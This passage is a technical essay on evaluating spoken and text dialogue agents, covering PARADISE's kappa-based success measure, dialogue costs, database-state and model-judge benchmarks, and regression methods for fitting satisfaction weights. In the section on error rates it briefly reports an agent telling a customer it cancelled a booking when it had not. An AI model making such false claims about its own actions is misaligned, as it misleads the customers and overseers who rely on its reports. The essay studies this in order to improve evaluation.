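In a footnote, Walker and colleagues warn that using one matrix for all the attributes inflates kappa. The chance calculation then includes guesses such as "8 pm" for a city, so it underestimates chance agreement. Departure city alone has only four values, and its chance agreement is 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.265. The confirming system's agreement of 0.78 therefore gives a kappa of 0.70. As one remedy, they suggest averaging kappa over the attributes, which is possible with their invented data.

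| Attribute | Chance agreement | Kappa, confirming system | Kappa, quick system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | 0.265 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Arrival city | 0.255 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Departure range | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Departure time | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| One matrix for everything | 0.079 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The confirming system still wins, by a wider margin. The inflation matters more when comparing systems that do different tasks, which is what Walker and colleagues wanted kappa for. Pooling four attributes divides the average chance agreement by four, and pooling ten would divide it by ten, so kappa barely corrects for chance in a task with many attributes.

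Kappa also gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train over a local one, as Walker and colleagues concede. It requires an answer key, and only an experimenter who assigned the scenario knows for certain what the caller wanted. With real callers, someone has to judge whether each call succeeded. Even in the laboratory, people misread their instructions or change their minds. Möller's *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services* therefore lists finer labels for success. They separate calls in which the system or the user gave up a constraint, calls that correctly established that no solution exists, and failures due to the system from failures due to the user. The travel systems in DARPA's later Communicator programme got a three-way score for much the same reason.

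### What a conversation costs

A dialogue cost is anything in the conversation that a developer wants to keep low. Efficiency costs are amounts, such as the number of turns or the time taken. Quality costs are problems in the conversation, including repairs, delays before the system answers, and replies that don't fit the context.

The measured length of a dialogue depends on whether it is counted in utterances or turns. In the example calls that Walker and colleagues use, the confirming system's call has 23 utterances and the quick system's has 10. They count each sentence separately, so "Do you want to leave from Trento? Yes or No?" is two utterances. The same calls have 17 and 7 turns.

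Counting repairs takes more work, because someone has to decide which utterances are repairs and what they repair. In PARADISE, the evaluator tags every utterance with the attributes it helps to settle. In the quick system's call, the system asks when the caller wants to leave "from Merano to Milano", and the caller replies, "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening." That reply corrects the departure city and supplies the departure range. An utterance tagged with N attributes counts as 1/N of an utterance for each, so only half of this reply counts as a repair, and the call's repair total is 0.5.

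The confirming system's call has 10 repair utterances, eight of them about the departure city. The system had heard Milano correctly, but the caller's "no" to "from Trento to Milano" left it unclear which city was wrong, so the other two utterances confirm Milano. The developer could not have learned from the total alone that these two came from asking about two cities in one question.

In a proposal to the International Telecommunication Union, Möller collected such measures from about 15 years of evaluations and noted whether software can extract each one or an expert has to annotate it. The table gives a selection.

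| Kind of measure | Software can log | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue as a whole | Duration, response delays, time per turn | Questions asked, new information per query |
| Trouble in the conversation | Time-outs, utterances the recogniser rejected | Requests for help, attempts to interrupt or cancel, turns spent on corrections |
| Cooperativeness | | Whether each reply was appropriate |
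| Task | | Success label, kappa |
| Speech input | | Transcripts for counting word errors, whether the system understood |

The middle column contains mostly lengths and delays. The measures closest to what a caller cares about are in the right-hand column, so a fully automatic score built from Möller's catalogue would leave out most of them. This is now somewhat less of a problem for text agents, because their input needs no transcription and their actions are logged.

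Query density is the average number of new pieces of information that the system correctly takes in per user query. The train callers each have three pieces to give, two cities and a departure range. If every caller turn counts as a query, the confirming system's call has a density of 3/8, or 0.38, and the quick system's has a density of 1. Unlike duration, query density doesn't penalise a system for handling a complicated request. But Möller cautions that the user's influence on such figures cannot be separated from the system's, since a system's questions shape how people talk to it. Differences between people can also be larger than differences between systems.

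### Error rates

For speech recognition, the standard error measure compares the recogniser's output with a transcript:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) / words spoken

Suppose a caller says, "I want to go from Torino to Milano." If the recogniser returns "I want to go from Trento to Milano", one word of eight is wrong and the error rate is 12.5 percent. If it returns "I want go from Torino Milano", two words are missing and the error rate is 25 percent, although this version is more useful. Concept accuracy corrects for this by scoring the attribute values the system extracted. Here the system gets only one of the two cities right from the first result but can get both from the second.

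Möller tested how well measures like these correlate with users' opinions. In a laboratory fitted out as a home, 24 people each had three sessions with a voice system that controlled lamps, blinds, a video recorder and an answering machine. They answered a 37-statement questionnaire after each session, and the experimenters derived 64 measures from the logs and annotations. The recogniser was not ready, so a human transcriber stood in for it, and word accuracy averaged 97.2 percent. The recognition and understanding measures were among those most strongly correlated with the ratings. Their Spearman correlations reached 0.6 with how well people felt they controlled the interaction, and about 0.4 with overall quality. Möller found this astonishing, given how few errors there were for users to notice.

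A recognition error that would barely change word error rate can still make a task fail. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, found this in the voice tests of *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026. An agent that misheard one letter of a confirmation code could not verify the caller's identity, and everything after that failed.

Text-based agents make other kinds of mistakes. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses a language model to label the errors in each conversation. The labels include calling the right tool with a wrong value (such as refunding the wrong order), calling a tool irrelevant to the request, misreading a result and breaching company policy. An error is critical if it makes the task fail or if it breaks an important security or policy rule, even when the task succeeds. The paper reports errors per 100 agent turns,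 which favours agents that take more turns, because three errors give a rate of 15 over 20 turns but only 10 over 30. Counting errors per conversation would remove this advantage.

False statements are a particular problem with language models. For example, an agent can tell a customer that it has cancelled a booking when it has not. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Veritas* to argue that an automatic checker should rely on the database rather than the conversation. Both the customer and a reader of the transcript could easily miss the error.

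### Actual and perceived success

Actual success is whether the conversation achieved the goal, judged against a key or by an expert. Perceived success is what users say when asked whether they got what they wanted. In Möller's home-control study, the correlation between actual and perceived success was very low, as was the correlation between how long the conversations lasted and how long people thought they had lasted.

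Möller then fitted PARADISE-style formulas to the ratings, using task success as judged by either the annotators or the users. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings (R-squared) that each formula accounts for when either all 64 measures or only five were available.

| Rating to predict | Measures available | With annotators' verdict | With users' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 64 | 0.247 | 0.409 |
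| Overall quality | 5 | 0.091 | 0.310 |
| User satisfaction | 64 | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| User satisfaction | 5 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Average of all 37 answers | 64 | 0.420 | 0.459 |
| Average of all 37 answers | 5 | 0.133 | 0.305 |

Users' own judgement of task success does better in every row except one, where the two measures tie. Some of this advantage may be real, because people who believe they succeeded have a reason to be pleased. But the same person rates both success and satisfaction on the same form, and someone in a cheerful mood will tend to rate both higher. If mood accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating, the two will correlate at 0.20 even if nothing else connects them.

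Möller notes that the AT&T group's own formulas used the users' judgement of success. Such a formula overstates how well a developer can predict satisfaction from logs alone, because the logs don't contain the user's opinion. It also requires a survey, which defeats much of its purpose. Asking callers to write down the departure time they were given, and checking it against the answer key, would remove most of the effect of their mood on the success measure.

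A survey at the end of a conversation also reaches people before they have checked the outcome, and some may feel differently once they have. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings before and after that check in tests of agents that operate a web browser for someone. A language model played the user, rated the agent from 1 to 5 and reported whether it believed the task was done. On tasks meant to change something on a website, the model rated the agent again after seeing what had changed.

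### Checking the final state of the database

When an agent can act, software can measure actual success by checking what the agent did. Sierra's τ-bench, first released in 2024, popularised this approach for customer service. A language model plays a customer with instructions hidden from the agent, and the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A program then compares the final database with the one a reference solution would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed.

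The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added further checks, and each task specifies which of them apply. They include tests of particular conditions, such as whether a customer's phone has a working connection, and a comparison of the agent's actions with the reference solution's. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a bank with about 700 policy documents, where success might mean that the agent opened a dispute and froze a card. As in PARADISE, the agent can usually take any route to the outcome. Unlike kappa, the score gives no partial credit and does not correct for success by chance.

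Success rates that make no allowance for luck can overstate an agent's ability. Zhang and colleagues ran deliberately right and wrong solutions through the official checks on 146 airline and banking tasks. On 24 of them, all in the airline part, the correct course is to leave the database alone, usually because the customer wants something the policy forbids. The checks on 23 of those require nothing else, so an agent that does nothing would pass nearly half of the 50 airline tasks. On 33 other tasks, doing nothing fails, but solutions that skip a step or get one value slightly wrong pass about half the time. On the remaining 89 tasks, every wrong solution the researchers tried failed.

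A wrong answer key can fail correct runs and pass incorrect ones. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review one model's runs on 112 τ²-bench tasks and found 11 wrong verdicts. Eight were failures that should have been passes. In one, a customer cancelled two bookings and asked what her other flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check searched for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. The other three were passes that should have been failures, including a run where the agent handed the customer to a human without processing the two returns she had asked for.

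Some tasks have no single right answer key. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found that the written policy allows more than one defensible action in 7 of the 50 airline tasks. For example, it forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger change cabin, and it leaves open whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. Three models passed 37 percent of their runs on these seven tasks and 51 percent on the rest. Removing the seven raised GPT-5's score from 60.0 to 64.5 percent and the other two models' scores by less than a point, so the ambiguity hurt the strongest model most. Sierra has since revised all seven tasks by changing the customers' instructions or the answer keys, but left the policy unchanged. As a result, one revised task permits the upgrade workaround and another requires the agent to refuse it.

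A checker written for the task can also fail an agent for doing what the user asked. In one of Li and colleagues' hiring tasks, the simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer, so the agent stopped before sending it. The checker failed the agent because no offer had gone out, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. Such cases made up 11.2 percent of the runs that lost points.

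The simulated customer is another source of error. Barres and colleagues found that it made mistakes in 40 percent of retail conversations, and critical ones in 12 percent. Those figures fell to 16 and 6 percent in their telephone-support tasks, where the settings of a mock phone limit what the simulated customer can do and report. Some of an agent's failures are therefore caused by the simulated customer. Final-state checks also don't measure how long a task takes. Sierra reports that some models take nine times as long as others to reach similar success rates.

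### Experts and language-model judges

Many requests, such as a question about which of two insurance plans is cheaper, leave nothing in a database to check. Experts can read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded, but Vaghasiya and colleagues' reviewers needed 89 hours for 496 tasks, or nearly 11 minutes each. Developers therefore often ask a language model to judge. The judge in *ToolTurns* (2026) receives one request, the conversation about it, a record of the agent's tool calls and the final answer. It is instructed to be strict, verify facts against the record and give no credit for partial progress.

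Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found in *GAUGE* that a judge given the customer's goal and the tool calls ranked a random successful conversation above a random failed one 73 percent of the time. A judge given only the conversation did so 49 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

Model judges can also be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues examined MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a model judges the answers to 500 tasks. When they submitted identical answers twice, with the model's randomness set to zero, the verdict changed on 72 tasks. The instructions allow numbers to be up to 5 percent off, but the judge failed answers that were 4 percent off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6 percent off on 40. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran another benchmark, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same agent and got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. The agent's behavior varied between runs,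 and so did the scoring, because the evaluator writes new criteria for each task every time.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose having a program check the facts first and a model judge only matters such as tone, without being able to overturn a failed check. On 420 runs of their own tasks, this method agreed with experts 95.5 percent of the time, and in all 19 disagreements it failed a run that the experts passed. Because the experts passed 365 runs, a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them 87 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.83 when chance is estimated from the pass rates of both the method and the experts, as Zhang and colleagues do for checkers.

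## Fitting the weights by regression

PARADISE combines task success and dialogue costs into one score, which Walker and colleagues call performance:

performance = α × z(kappa) − w₁ × z(first cost) − w₂ × z(second cost) − …

Kappa measures success, and the weights α, w₁ and w₂ determine how much each measure counts. The function z converts a measurement to a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

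z(x) = (x − mean of x) / standard deviation of x

In a set of calls that averages 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances has a z-score of −0.83. Without z-scores, the weights would depend on the units. A delay in milliseconds would get one-thousandth the weight of the same delay in seconds.

In the Italian train comparison, nobody knew how many extra turns a successful call was worth. PARADISE estimates the weights from users' ratings by linear regression. Walker and colleagues demonstrated this on 16 invented calls.

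### Sixteen invented calls

Eight callers use each system and rate it from 1 to 6. The last column gives the rating that the fitted formula predicts for each caller, and is not in the paper.

| Caller | System | Rating | Kappa | Utterances | Repairs | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirming | 1 | 1 | 46 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Confirming | 2 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Confirming | 2 | 1 | 52 | 30 | 2.0 |
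| 4 | Confirming | 3 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 5 | Confirming | 4 | 1 | 23 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 6 | Confirming | 2 | 1 | 50 | 36 | 1.3 |
| 7 | Confirming | 1 | 0.46 | 75 | 30 | 0.8 |
| 8 | Confirming | 1 | 0.19 | 60 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 9 | Quick | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | Quick | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 11 | Quick | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 12 | Quick | 5 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 13 | Quick | 1 | 0.19 | 45 | 18 | 1.6 |
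| 14 | Quick | 1 | 0.46 | 50 | 22 | 1.7 |
| 15 | Quick | 2 | 0.19 | 34 | 18 | 1.6 |
| 16 | Quick | 2 | 0.46 | 40 | 18 | 2.2 |

Regression starts from a formula with unknown numbers in it:

predicted rating = a + b × kappa + c × repairs

Any choice of a, b and c gives a predicted rating for every caller, and the error is the difference between that prediction and the real rating. Least squares chooses the a, b and c that make the sum of the squared errors smallest. Squaring keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out. Predicting the average rating, 2.75, for everyone gives a sum of 51, while the least squares formula, 3.33 + 2.12 × kappa − 0.116 × repairs, gives 4.1. R-squared is therefore 1 − 4.1/51, or 0.92.

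With only two predictors, the weights on z-scores follow from three correlations. Satisfaction correlates 0.596 with kappa and −0.877 with repairs, and kappa correlates −0.252 with repairs. If kappa and repairs were unrelated, the weights would simply be their correlations with satisfaction. But callers with fewer repairs also tend to succeed, so each correlation includes some credit that belongs to the other measure. Regression subtracts it:

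- Kappa: (0.596 − 0.877 × 0.252) / (1 − 0.252²) = 0.40
- Repairs: (−0.877 + 0.596 × 0.252) / (1 − 0.252²) = −0.78

The performance function is therefore

performance = 0.40 × z(kappa) − 0.78 × z(repairs)

Multiplying each weight by its correlation and adding the results gives R-squared again: 0.40 × 0.596 + 0.776 × 0.877 = 0.92. The fit does not depend heavily on the exact weights. Guessing 0.5 for kappa and −0.5 for repairs, without any regression, would still account for 85 percent of the variation in these ratings.

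### Which train system is better

The confirming system has a higher average kappa than the quick system, 0.83 against 0.66, but its calls average 27 repairs against 10. In z-scores, it is 0.24 above the overall average for success and 0.69 above it for repairs. Its average performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44, and the quick system's is +0.44. The confirming system would score higher only if the weight on success were more than 2.8 times the weight on repairs, but the weight on success fitted to these callers' ratings is about half the weight on repairs.

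The formula in the original units puts kappa and repairs on the same scale, which Danieli and Gerbino lacked. Getting all four details right instead of two raises kappa from 0.46 to 1, which adds 1.14 points to the predicted rating. Ten repairs lower it by about the same amount.

Walker and colleagues then ran a t test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter around them. The difference was significant only at p < 0.07. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would appear in about one in 15 experiments, so they called the difference a trend and expected a test with more users to show whether it was real.

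The average ratings from the 16 calls already show that these callers preferred the quick system, by 3.5 to 2.0. The formula adds the reason for this preference and a way to score later calls that nobody rates. The quick system's average combines four high ratings (5 and 6) with four low ones (1 and 2), so a railway that wants few very bad calls might weigh the ratings differently. The data are invented, so the example shows how to resolve the dilemma but does not resolve it for the real callers in Turin.

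The formula can also score parts of a call. To compare how the two systems repair a misheard departure city, Walker and colleagues used kappa for that detail alone (0.70 and 0.33) and assumed averages of 6 and 1.38 repair utterances. The same weights give −0.28 for the confirming system's repairs and +0.45 for the quick system's. Scoring parts this way would let a developer test several design choices in one experiment, such as how to confirm a city and how to present the departure time. But nobody rated the parts separately, so the calculation assumes that weights fitted to whole calls also apply to parts of calls. Walker and colleagues said this assumption needed testing.

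The arithmetic is also flawed. They z-scored kappa using only two values, one per system, and any two different values have z-scores of +0.71 and −0.71, however close together they are. Kappas of 0.70 and 0.69 would have given the same result as 0.70 and 0.33. With so few values, it is better to use the means and standard deviations from individual calls.

### Why the number of utterances dropped out

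Walker and colleagues first fitted the formula with all three measures. Only kappa and repairs were significant, so they dropped utterances and refitted it. Yet of the three measures, utterances have the strongest correlation with satisfaction, at −0.91. Fitting every combination of the measures to the 16 calls shows why utterances were not significant.

| Measures in the formula | R-squared |
|---|---|
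| Kappa | 0.36 |
| Repairs | 0.77 |
| Utterances | 0.83 |
| Utterances and repairs | 0.84 |
| Kappa and utterances | 0.87 |
| Kappa and repairs | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.92 |

The number of utterances and the number of repairs are collinear, meaning that they overlap as predictors. They correlate at 0.91, partly because every repair is itself an utterance. Once repairs are in the formula, the number of utterances adds almost nothing. Utterances also correlate more strongly with kappa (−0.46) than repairs do (−0.25), because failed calls are longer, so repairs are the better predictor to combine with kappa.

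With all three measures in the formula, the weight on utterances is −0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.69 to +0.37. The data are compatible with length lowering satisfaction a lot or not at all, so they don't establish that callers are indifferent to long calls. The long calls in this set are nearly the same calls as those with many repairs, so the regression has little basis for separating the two effects. A developer could separate them better by collecting calls that are long for other reasons, such as a complicated journey.

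The weights are also easier to read if the formula counts repairs separately from all other utterances, and the predictions stay the same. Each repair lowers the predicted rating by 0.112 points, and each other utterance lowers it by 0.016. The second figure is very uncertain, for the same reason as before, but it is a better guess than the zero that dropping the measure implies.

### Z-scoring the ratings too

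Repeating the regression as the 1997 paper describes it, with z-scores for kappa and repairs but the ratings left on their 1-to-6 scale, gives weights of 0.74 and −1.43. The published weights of 0.40 and −0.78 appear only if the ratings are z-scored too. Hajdinjak and Mihelič pointed out that several PARADISE papers did not mention this step. Both sets of weights rank systems identically, because the first is the second multiplied by 1.84, the standard deviation of the ratings.

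It does matter when a developer wants a prediction in stars, because the output of the published formula is a z-score. The conversion is:

predicted rating = mean rating + standard deviation of ratings × performance

Caller 5 succeeded completely and had 10 repairs. The z-scores are 0.73 for kappa and −0.69 for repairs, so performance is 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69 = 0.83. The predicted rating is 2.75 + 1.84 × 0.83 = 4.3, and caller 5 gave a 4.

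Hajdinjak and Mihelič argued that converting predictions back to stars also makes them more accurate, because the error becomes smaller relative to the rating. The relative error does shrink, but it is hard to see that as a gain. Caller 4 gave a 3 and the formula predicts 3.1. The error is 4 percent of the rating but 46 percent of its z-score, because a rating near the average has a z-score near zero. The prediction is equally far off in both cases, and R-squared is the same on either scale. The better reason to convert back is that people understand stars more easily than z-scores.

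A developer who scores a new version of the system has to compute its z-scores with the means and standard deviations from the original data. Z-scores computed from the new version's own calls would average zero, and so would its performance score, however good or bad the system was.

The weights also reflect how much each measure varied. Kappa's standard deviation in the invented calls is 0.35, so a typical difference in success moves the rating by 0.74 points. If nearly everyone succeeded and the standard deviation were 0.10, a typical difference would move it by only 0.21, even though a failure would annoy a caller just as much. In Hajdinjak and Mihelič's two experiments, kappa averaged 0.94 and 0.98, which left little variation to predict ratings from. A small z-score weight can mean that users don't care about the measure or that the system rarely does badly on it.

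### Choosing which measures to keep

Real studies have many more than three candidate measures. Hajdinjak and Mihelič started with 25, ranging from response time to the share of replies reporting that no weather data was available. They recommended removing one of any two measures whose correlation is above 0.7 or below −0.7, then applying backward elimination to the rest, which removes measures one at a time. They also removed outliers before fitting.

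Their reason for the 0.7 rule is that when two measures are highly correlated, small changes in the data produce large changes in the weights. Suppose call duration and number of turns correlate at 0.9 with each other, and at −0.8 and −0.5 with satisfaction. The weights come out at −1.84 for duration and +1.16 for turns, so the weight for turns is positive even though turns correlate negatively with satisfaction. (Weights are guaranteed not to exceed 1 in size only when the measures are uncorrelated, although Hajdinjak and Mihelič state that they never can.) *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* also warns that signs can reverse in this way and gives the same threshold.

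The threshold is a convention, though. Another common check is the variance inflation factor, which shows how much a measure's overlap with all the others increases the uncertainty of its weight. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers* reports that some statisticians see a problem at 10 and others at 3. In the 16 calls, the factor is 9.1 for utterances and 7.7 for repairs, so both are acceptable with a cut-off of 10 but not with a cut-off of 3.

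A fixed threshold can also lead to different lists of measures in different studies. In Hajdinjak and Mihelič's first experiment, the share of replies that gave weather data correlated at −0.8 with the share that reported having none. In the second experiment, those two measures were only moderately correlated, and a different pair exceeded the threshold. The resulting formulas can therefore contain different measures even if users cared about the same things in both experiments.

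Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, goes further and argues that the usual remedies only sidestep the problem by biasing the estimates. The problem is how researchers interpret the weights. If two measures are strongly correlated, a wide confidence interval for each is a correct result, and deleting one narrows the interval for the other by assuming that the remaining measure accounts for their whole shared effect. Vanhove's argument seems right when the aim is to learn what annoys users. When the aim is only to predict ratings, the choice of method matters less. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* compared several methods on simulated data with highly correlated predictors and found little difference in how well they predicted. But the methods that dropped predictors were less consistent in which ones they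 chose, and their results could make the predictors they kept look more important than the ones they dropped.

**Backward elimination** starts with every candidate measure in the formula and repeatedly removes the one whose removal increases the sum of squared errors least. Hajdinjak and Mihelič stop when removing any remaining measure would increase that sum by more than a chosen multiple, between 2 and 4, of the average squared error (the sum divided by the difference between the number of users and the number of measures). They used 2. In the invented calls, the sum with all three measures is 3.96, and the average squared error is 3.96/13 = 0.30. Removing utterances adds 0.14, about half the average squared error, so utterances are dropped. Removing kappa next would add 26 times the new average, and removing repairs would add 98 times, so both stay.

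The opposite procedure, forward selection, starts with an empty formula and adds the most useful measure at each step. Here the first measure added is utterances. Adding kappa then raises R-squared from 0.83 to 0.87, but with 16 callers this gives a p of about 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the search stops with utterances alone. The same 16 calls therefore produce a formula based only on length, although the other procedure left length out. A developer using the formula without length would work on better recognition, while one using the length formula would try to reduce the number of questions.

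*State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, a 2020 review, reports that biostatisticians prefer backward elimination among such procedures because it starts from a plausible formula. But it describes a bias that affects all of them. They keep a measure with a weak effect mainly when chance makes it look stronger in the sample, so its weight tends to be too large. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide for medical researchers, recommends against stepwise selection.

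The harm from letting the data choose the measures depends on the amount of data. In *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues (2024) base their recommendations on the number of observations per candidate measure. With 10 or fewer, researchers should generally not let the data choose. Between 10 and 25, the choice may be unstable, so researchers should shrink the weights. Above 25, letting the data choose generally works, although the choice can still be unstable for weak effects. Ullmann and colleagues published these recommendations as advice to be tested by simulation.

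PARADISE studies often fall in the lowest group. The invented example has 16 callers for three candidates, or about five callers per candidate. Hajdinjak and Mihelič had 76 and 68 users for 25 candidates, or about three users per candidate, and Möller's home-control study had 72 sessions for 64 measures. With 200 rated conversations, a developer could reasonably let backward elimination choose among seven candidates.

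**Outliers** are observations far from the rest. Hajdinjak and Mihelič note that removing them is common in regression, and doing so raised the fit in both of their experiments. They were open about this, but they gave the fit with everyone included only in a footnote, so few readers of the main text would guess how much the fit depended on removing outliers.

It is sensible to remove outliers caused by measurement faults, such as a call that the telephone line cut off. Other outliers are ratings that the formula fails to predict, and removing them raises R-squared almost by definition. In the invented data, the two worst predictions are for callers 1 and 8, and nothing about their calls suggests a fault. Without them, R-squared rises from 0.92 to 0.95 and the value of full success rises from 2.12 rating points to 2.62. It is safer to write down the grounds for exclusion before looking at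 the ratings, and to report the results with and without the excluded calls.

### What statisticians recommend instead

*Developing clinical prediction models* advises researchers to choose candidate measures beforehand from earlier studies and expert knowledge, calculate how many the sample can support, and add them in order of expected importance until they reach that number. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, a 2025 review, gives similar advice and adds that highly correlated candidates should not all be included. For a telephone service, a developer might choose task success, one measure of recognition accuracy, repairs, and duration, and keep all four whatever their p-values. A formula built this way can't reveal that users care about something nobody thought of.

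Both works also recommend shrinking the weights toward zero. In penalised regression this happens during fitting, by minimising

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of squared weights)

instead of the squared errors alone. Large weights now have to earn their place by reducing the errors enough. This version is called ridge regression. Another version, the lasso, adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, which sets some of them to exactly zero and so also selects measures. The elastic net mixes the two. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation: they fit the formula on part of the data, see how well it predicts the rest, and repeat this with different parts and different values of λ.

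The next table shows what ridge regression does to the 16 calls with everything z-scored and λ set to 3 for illustration.

| | Kappa | Utterances | Repairs | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all three | 0.36 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.92 |
| Least squares, utterances removed | 0.40 | none | −0.78 | 0.92 |
| Ridge regression | 0.28 | −0.33 | −0.42 | 0.91 |

Ridge regression splits the weight more evenly between length and repairs and lowers R-squared by about one percentage point. This is a more cautious reading of two measures that are hard to tell apart, but the more even split comes from the penalty, not from evidence about callers. The lasso would be less suitable because it would keep only utterances under a strong penalty and bring repairs back under a weaker one.

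The 2024 guide warns that penalized methods can be unstable in small datasets and don't guarantee better predictions. Stepwise selection has some recent support. Vey, Heinze and Kieser (2026), in *Variable selection for clinical prediction models in low-dimensional data*, simulated datasets of 100 to 1,000 observations with 15 variables, eight of which affected the outcome. Linear regression with stepwise selection was the best overall at including those eight and leaving out the others when effects were linear, and it still did well when some were nonlinear. The elastic net kept nearly every variable. But the stepwise predictions were too extreme, too high for high outcomes and too low for low ones, while the elastic net's were well calibrated.

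If each measure takes a lot of work to collect, as when someone has to annotate repairs by hand, a short list chosen by backward elimination on plenty of data is defensible. If the measures can be computed automatically from the logs, there is little reason to discard any, and a penalised regression on all the measures chosen in advance will probably predict better.

### Testing the assumptions

A weighted sum of z-scores commits the developer to three assumptions about users, and even the invented data strain them.

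In a linear model, each additional repair lowers the predicted rating by the same amount. Among the ten callers who got everything right, ratings are 6 with no repairs or half a repair, 5 with one or three, 4 with ten, 3 with twenty, and 1 or 2 with thirty or more. Ratings fall by about a point over the first three repairs and by another over the next seven, so early repairs seem to matter more. The linear model also predicts a rating of 0.2 for caller 8, although the lowest possible rating is 1. Plotting the prediction errors against each measure shows where the relationship isn't linear. Replacing the count with its square root or logarithm is a simple remedy that gives the first few repairs more weight. According to the 2020 review, researchers usually just assume linearity.

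Additivity means that each repair lowers the predicted rating by the same amount whether or not the call succeeds. When separate lines are fitted, ratings fall by 0.12 points per repair for the ten successful callers and by 0.05 for the six others, whose ratings were already near the bottom. Six callers are far too few to establish a difference, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who gets the wrong train time is likely to be dissatisfied even without repairs. Walker and colleagues assumed additivity because success and costs such as repairs appeared to be independent. They said that later data might show otherwise, and suggested that in that case the data could be transformed or an interaction term added, which is a weight on the product of two measures such as kappa × repairs. Each interaction term adds another weight to fit, and ten measures form 45 possible pairs, so a developer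 has to choose a few beforehand.

The third assumption, which also underlies Pearson's correlation, is that ratings go up in equal steps. One test is to replace the ratings with their ranks, as in Spearman's correlation. For the invented calls, the weights then change from 0.40 and −0.78 to 0.48 and −0.67, so success goes from about half the weight of repairs to about 70 percent of it. The quick system still scores higher, but the trade-off between success and repairs is noticeably different. The problem is worst for a single star rating. A sum of eight survey answers, as in most PARADISE studies, has 33 possible values, and the unevenness of individual steps partly averages out.

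### Ordinal regression and trees

Ordinal regression drops the assumption of equal steps. It computes the same kind of weighted sum as before, but treats it as a hidden satisfaction score and estimates cut-points along it that separate one rating from the next. The cut-points can be any distance apart. In the most common form, the probability that a user gives a rating above k is

1 / (1 + e^(cut-point k − score))

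Suppose the cut-points on a five-star scale are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2.5, and a conversation's score is 1. The chance of more than one star is 95 percent, of more than two 88 percent, of more than three 62 percent, and of five 18 percent. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives a 5 percent chance of one star, 7 percent of two, 26 percent of three, 44 percent of four and 18 percent of five. This method can't predict a rating outside the scale. It is also more informative than a single predicted rating, because a developer can see whether a change makes one-star ratings less likely or only turns fours into fives.

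Ordinal regression needs enough users at every rating level to place the cut-points, and the invented data have only one caller who gave a 3 and one who gave a 4. Its common form also assumes that each measure shifts the odds equally at every cut-point. If repairs lower ratings from 5 to 4 but never from 2 to 1, a single weight for repairs is still wrong.

A decision tree doesn't assume linearity or additivity. An algorithm tries every way of dividing the callers in two by one measure, keeps the division that leaves the smallest total squared error around the two averages, and then divides each group again. On the 16 calls, it first separates the five callers with ten repairs or fewer, who average 5.2, from the eleven with 18 or more, who average 1.6. This division accounts for 86 percent of the variation. The second splits the eleven by length, into three calls of 40 utterances or fewer,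 with an average rating of 2.3, and eight longer ones, with an average of 1.4. The eight then divide by success: the four callers who got everything right average 1.75, and the other four all gave a 1. The tree uses success only for callers with many repairs, an interaction that nobody had to specify. But all five callers with few repairs succeeded, so the tree can't estimate how much failure would have affected their ratings. Dividing at 23 utterances also gives the same two groups as dividing at ten repairs, so collinearity makes the choice of measure for the first division arbitrary.

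A single tree can change completely when a few users are added or removed. Random forests reduce this problem by averaging many trees, each fitted to a random part of the data, and gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Both need more data than a typical laboratory study provides. Vey and colleagues found that regression methods predicted best with 250 observations or fewer, while random forests needed roughly 500 to 1,000 observations and not too much noise to do better, and users' ratings are noisy. Random forests also don't give one weight per measure, so a developer has to change the inputs and watch the predictions to learn how many repairs would offset a successful call.

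All these models use totals for the whole conversation, so ten repairs at the start count the same as ten at the end. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, researchers in 2009 modelled satisfaction as changing during the dialogue, with the judgement at each point depending on what has just happened and on the previous judgement. Fitting such a model requires ratings at many points in each conversation, which most PARADISE studies did not collect.

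## What the fitted weights show, and whether they carry over to new systems

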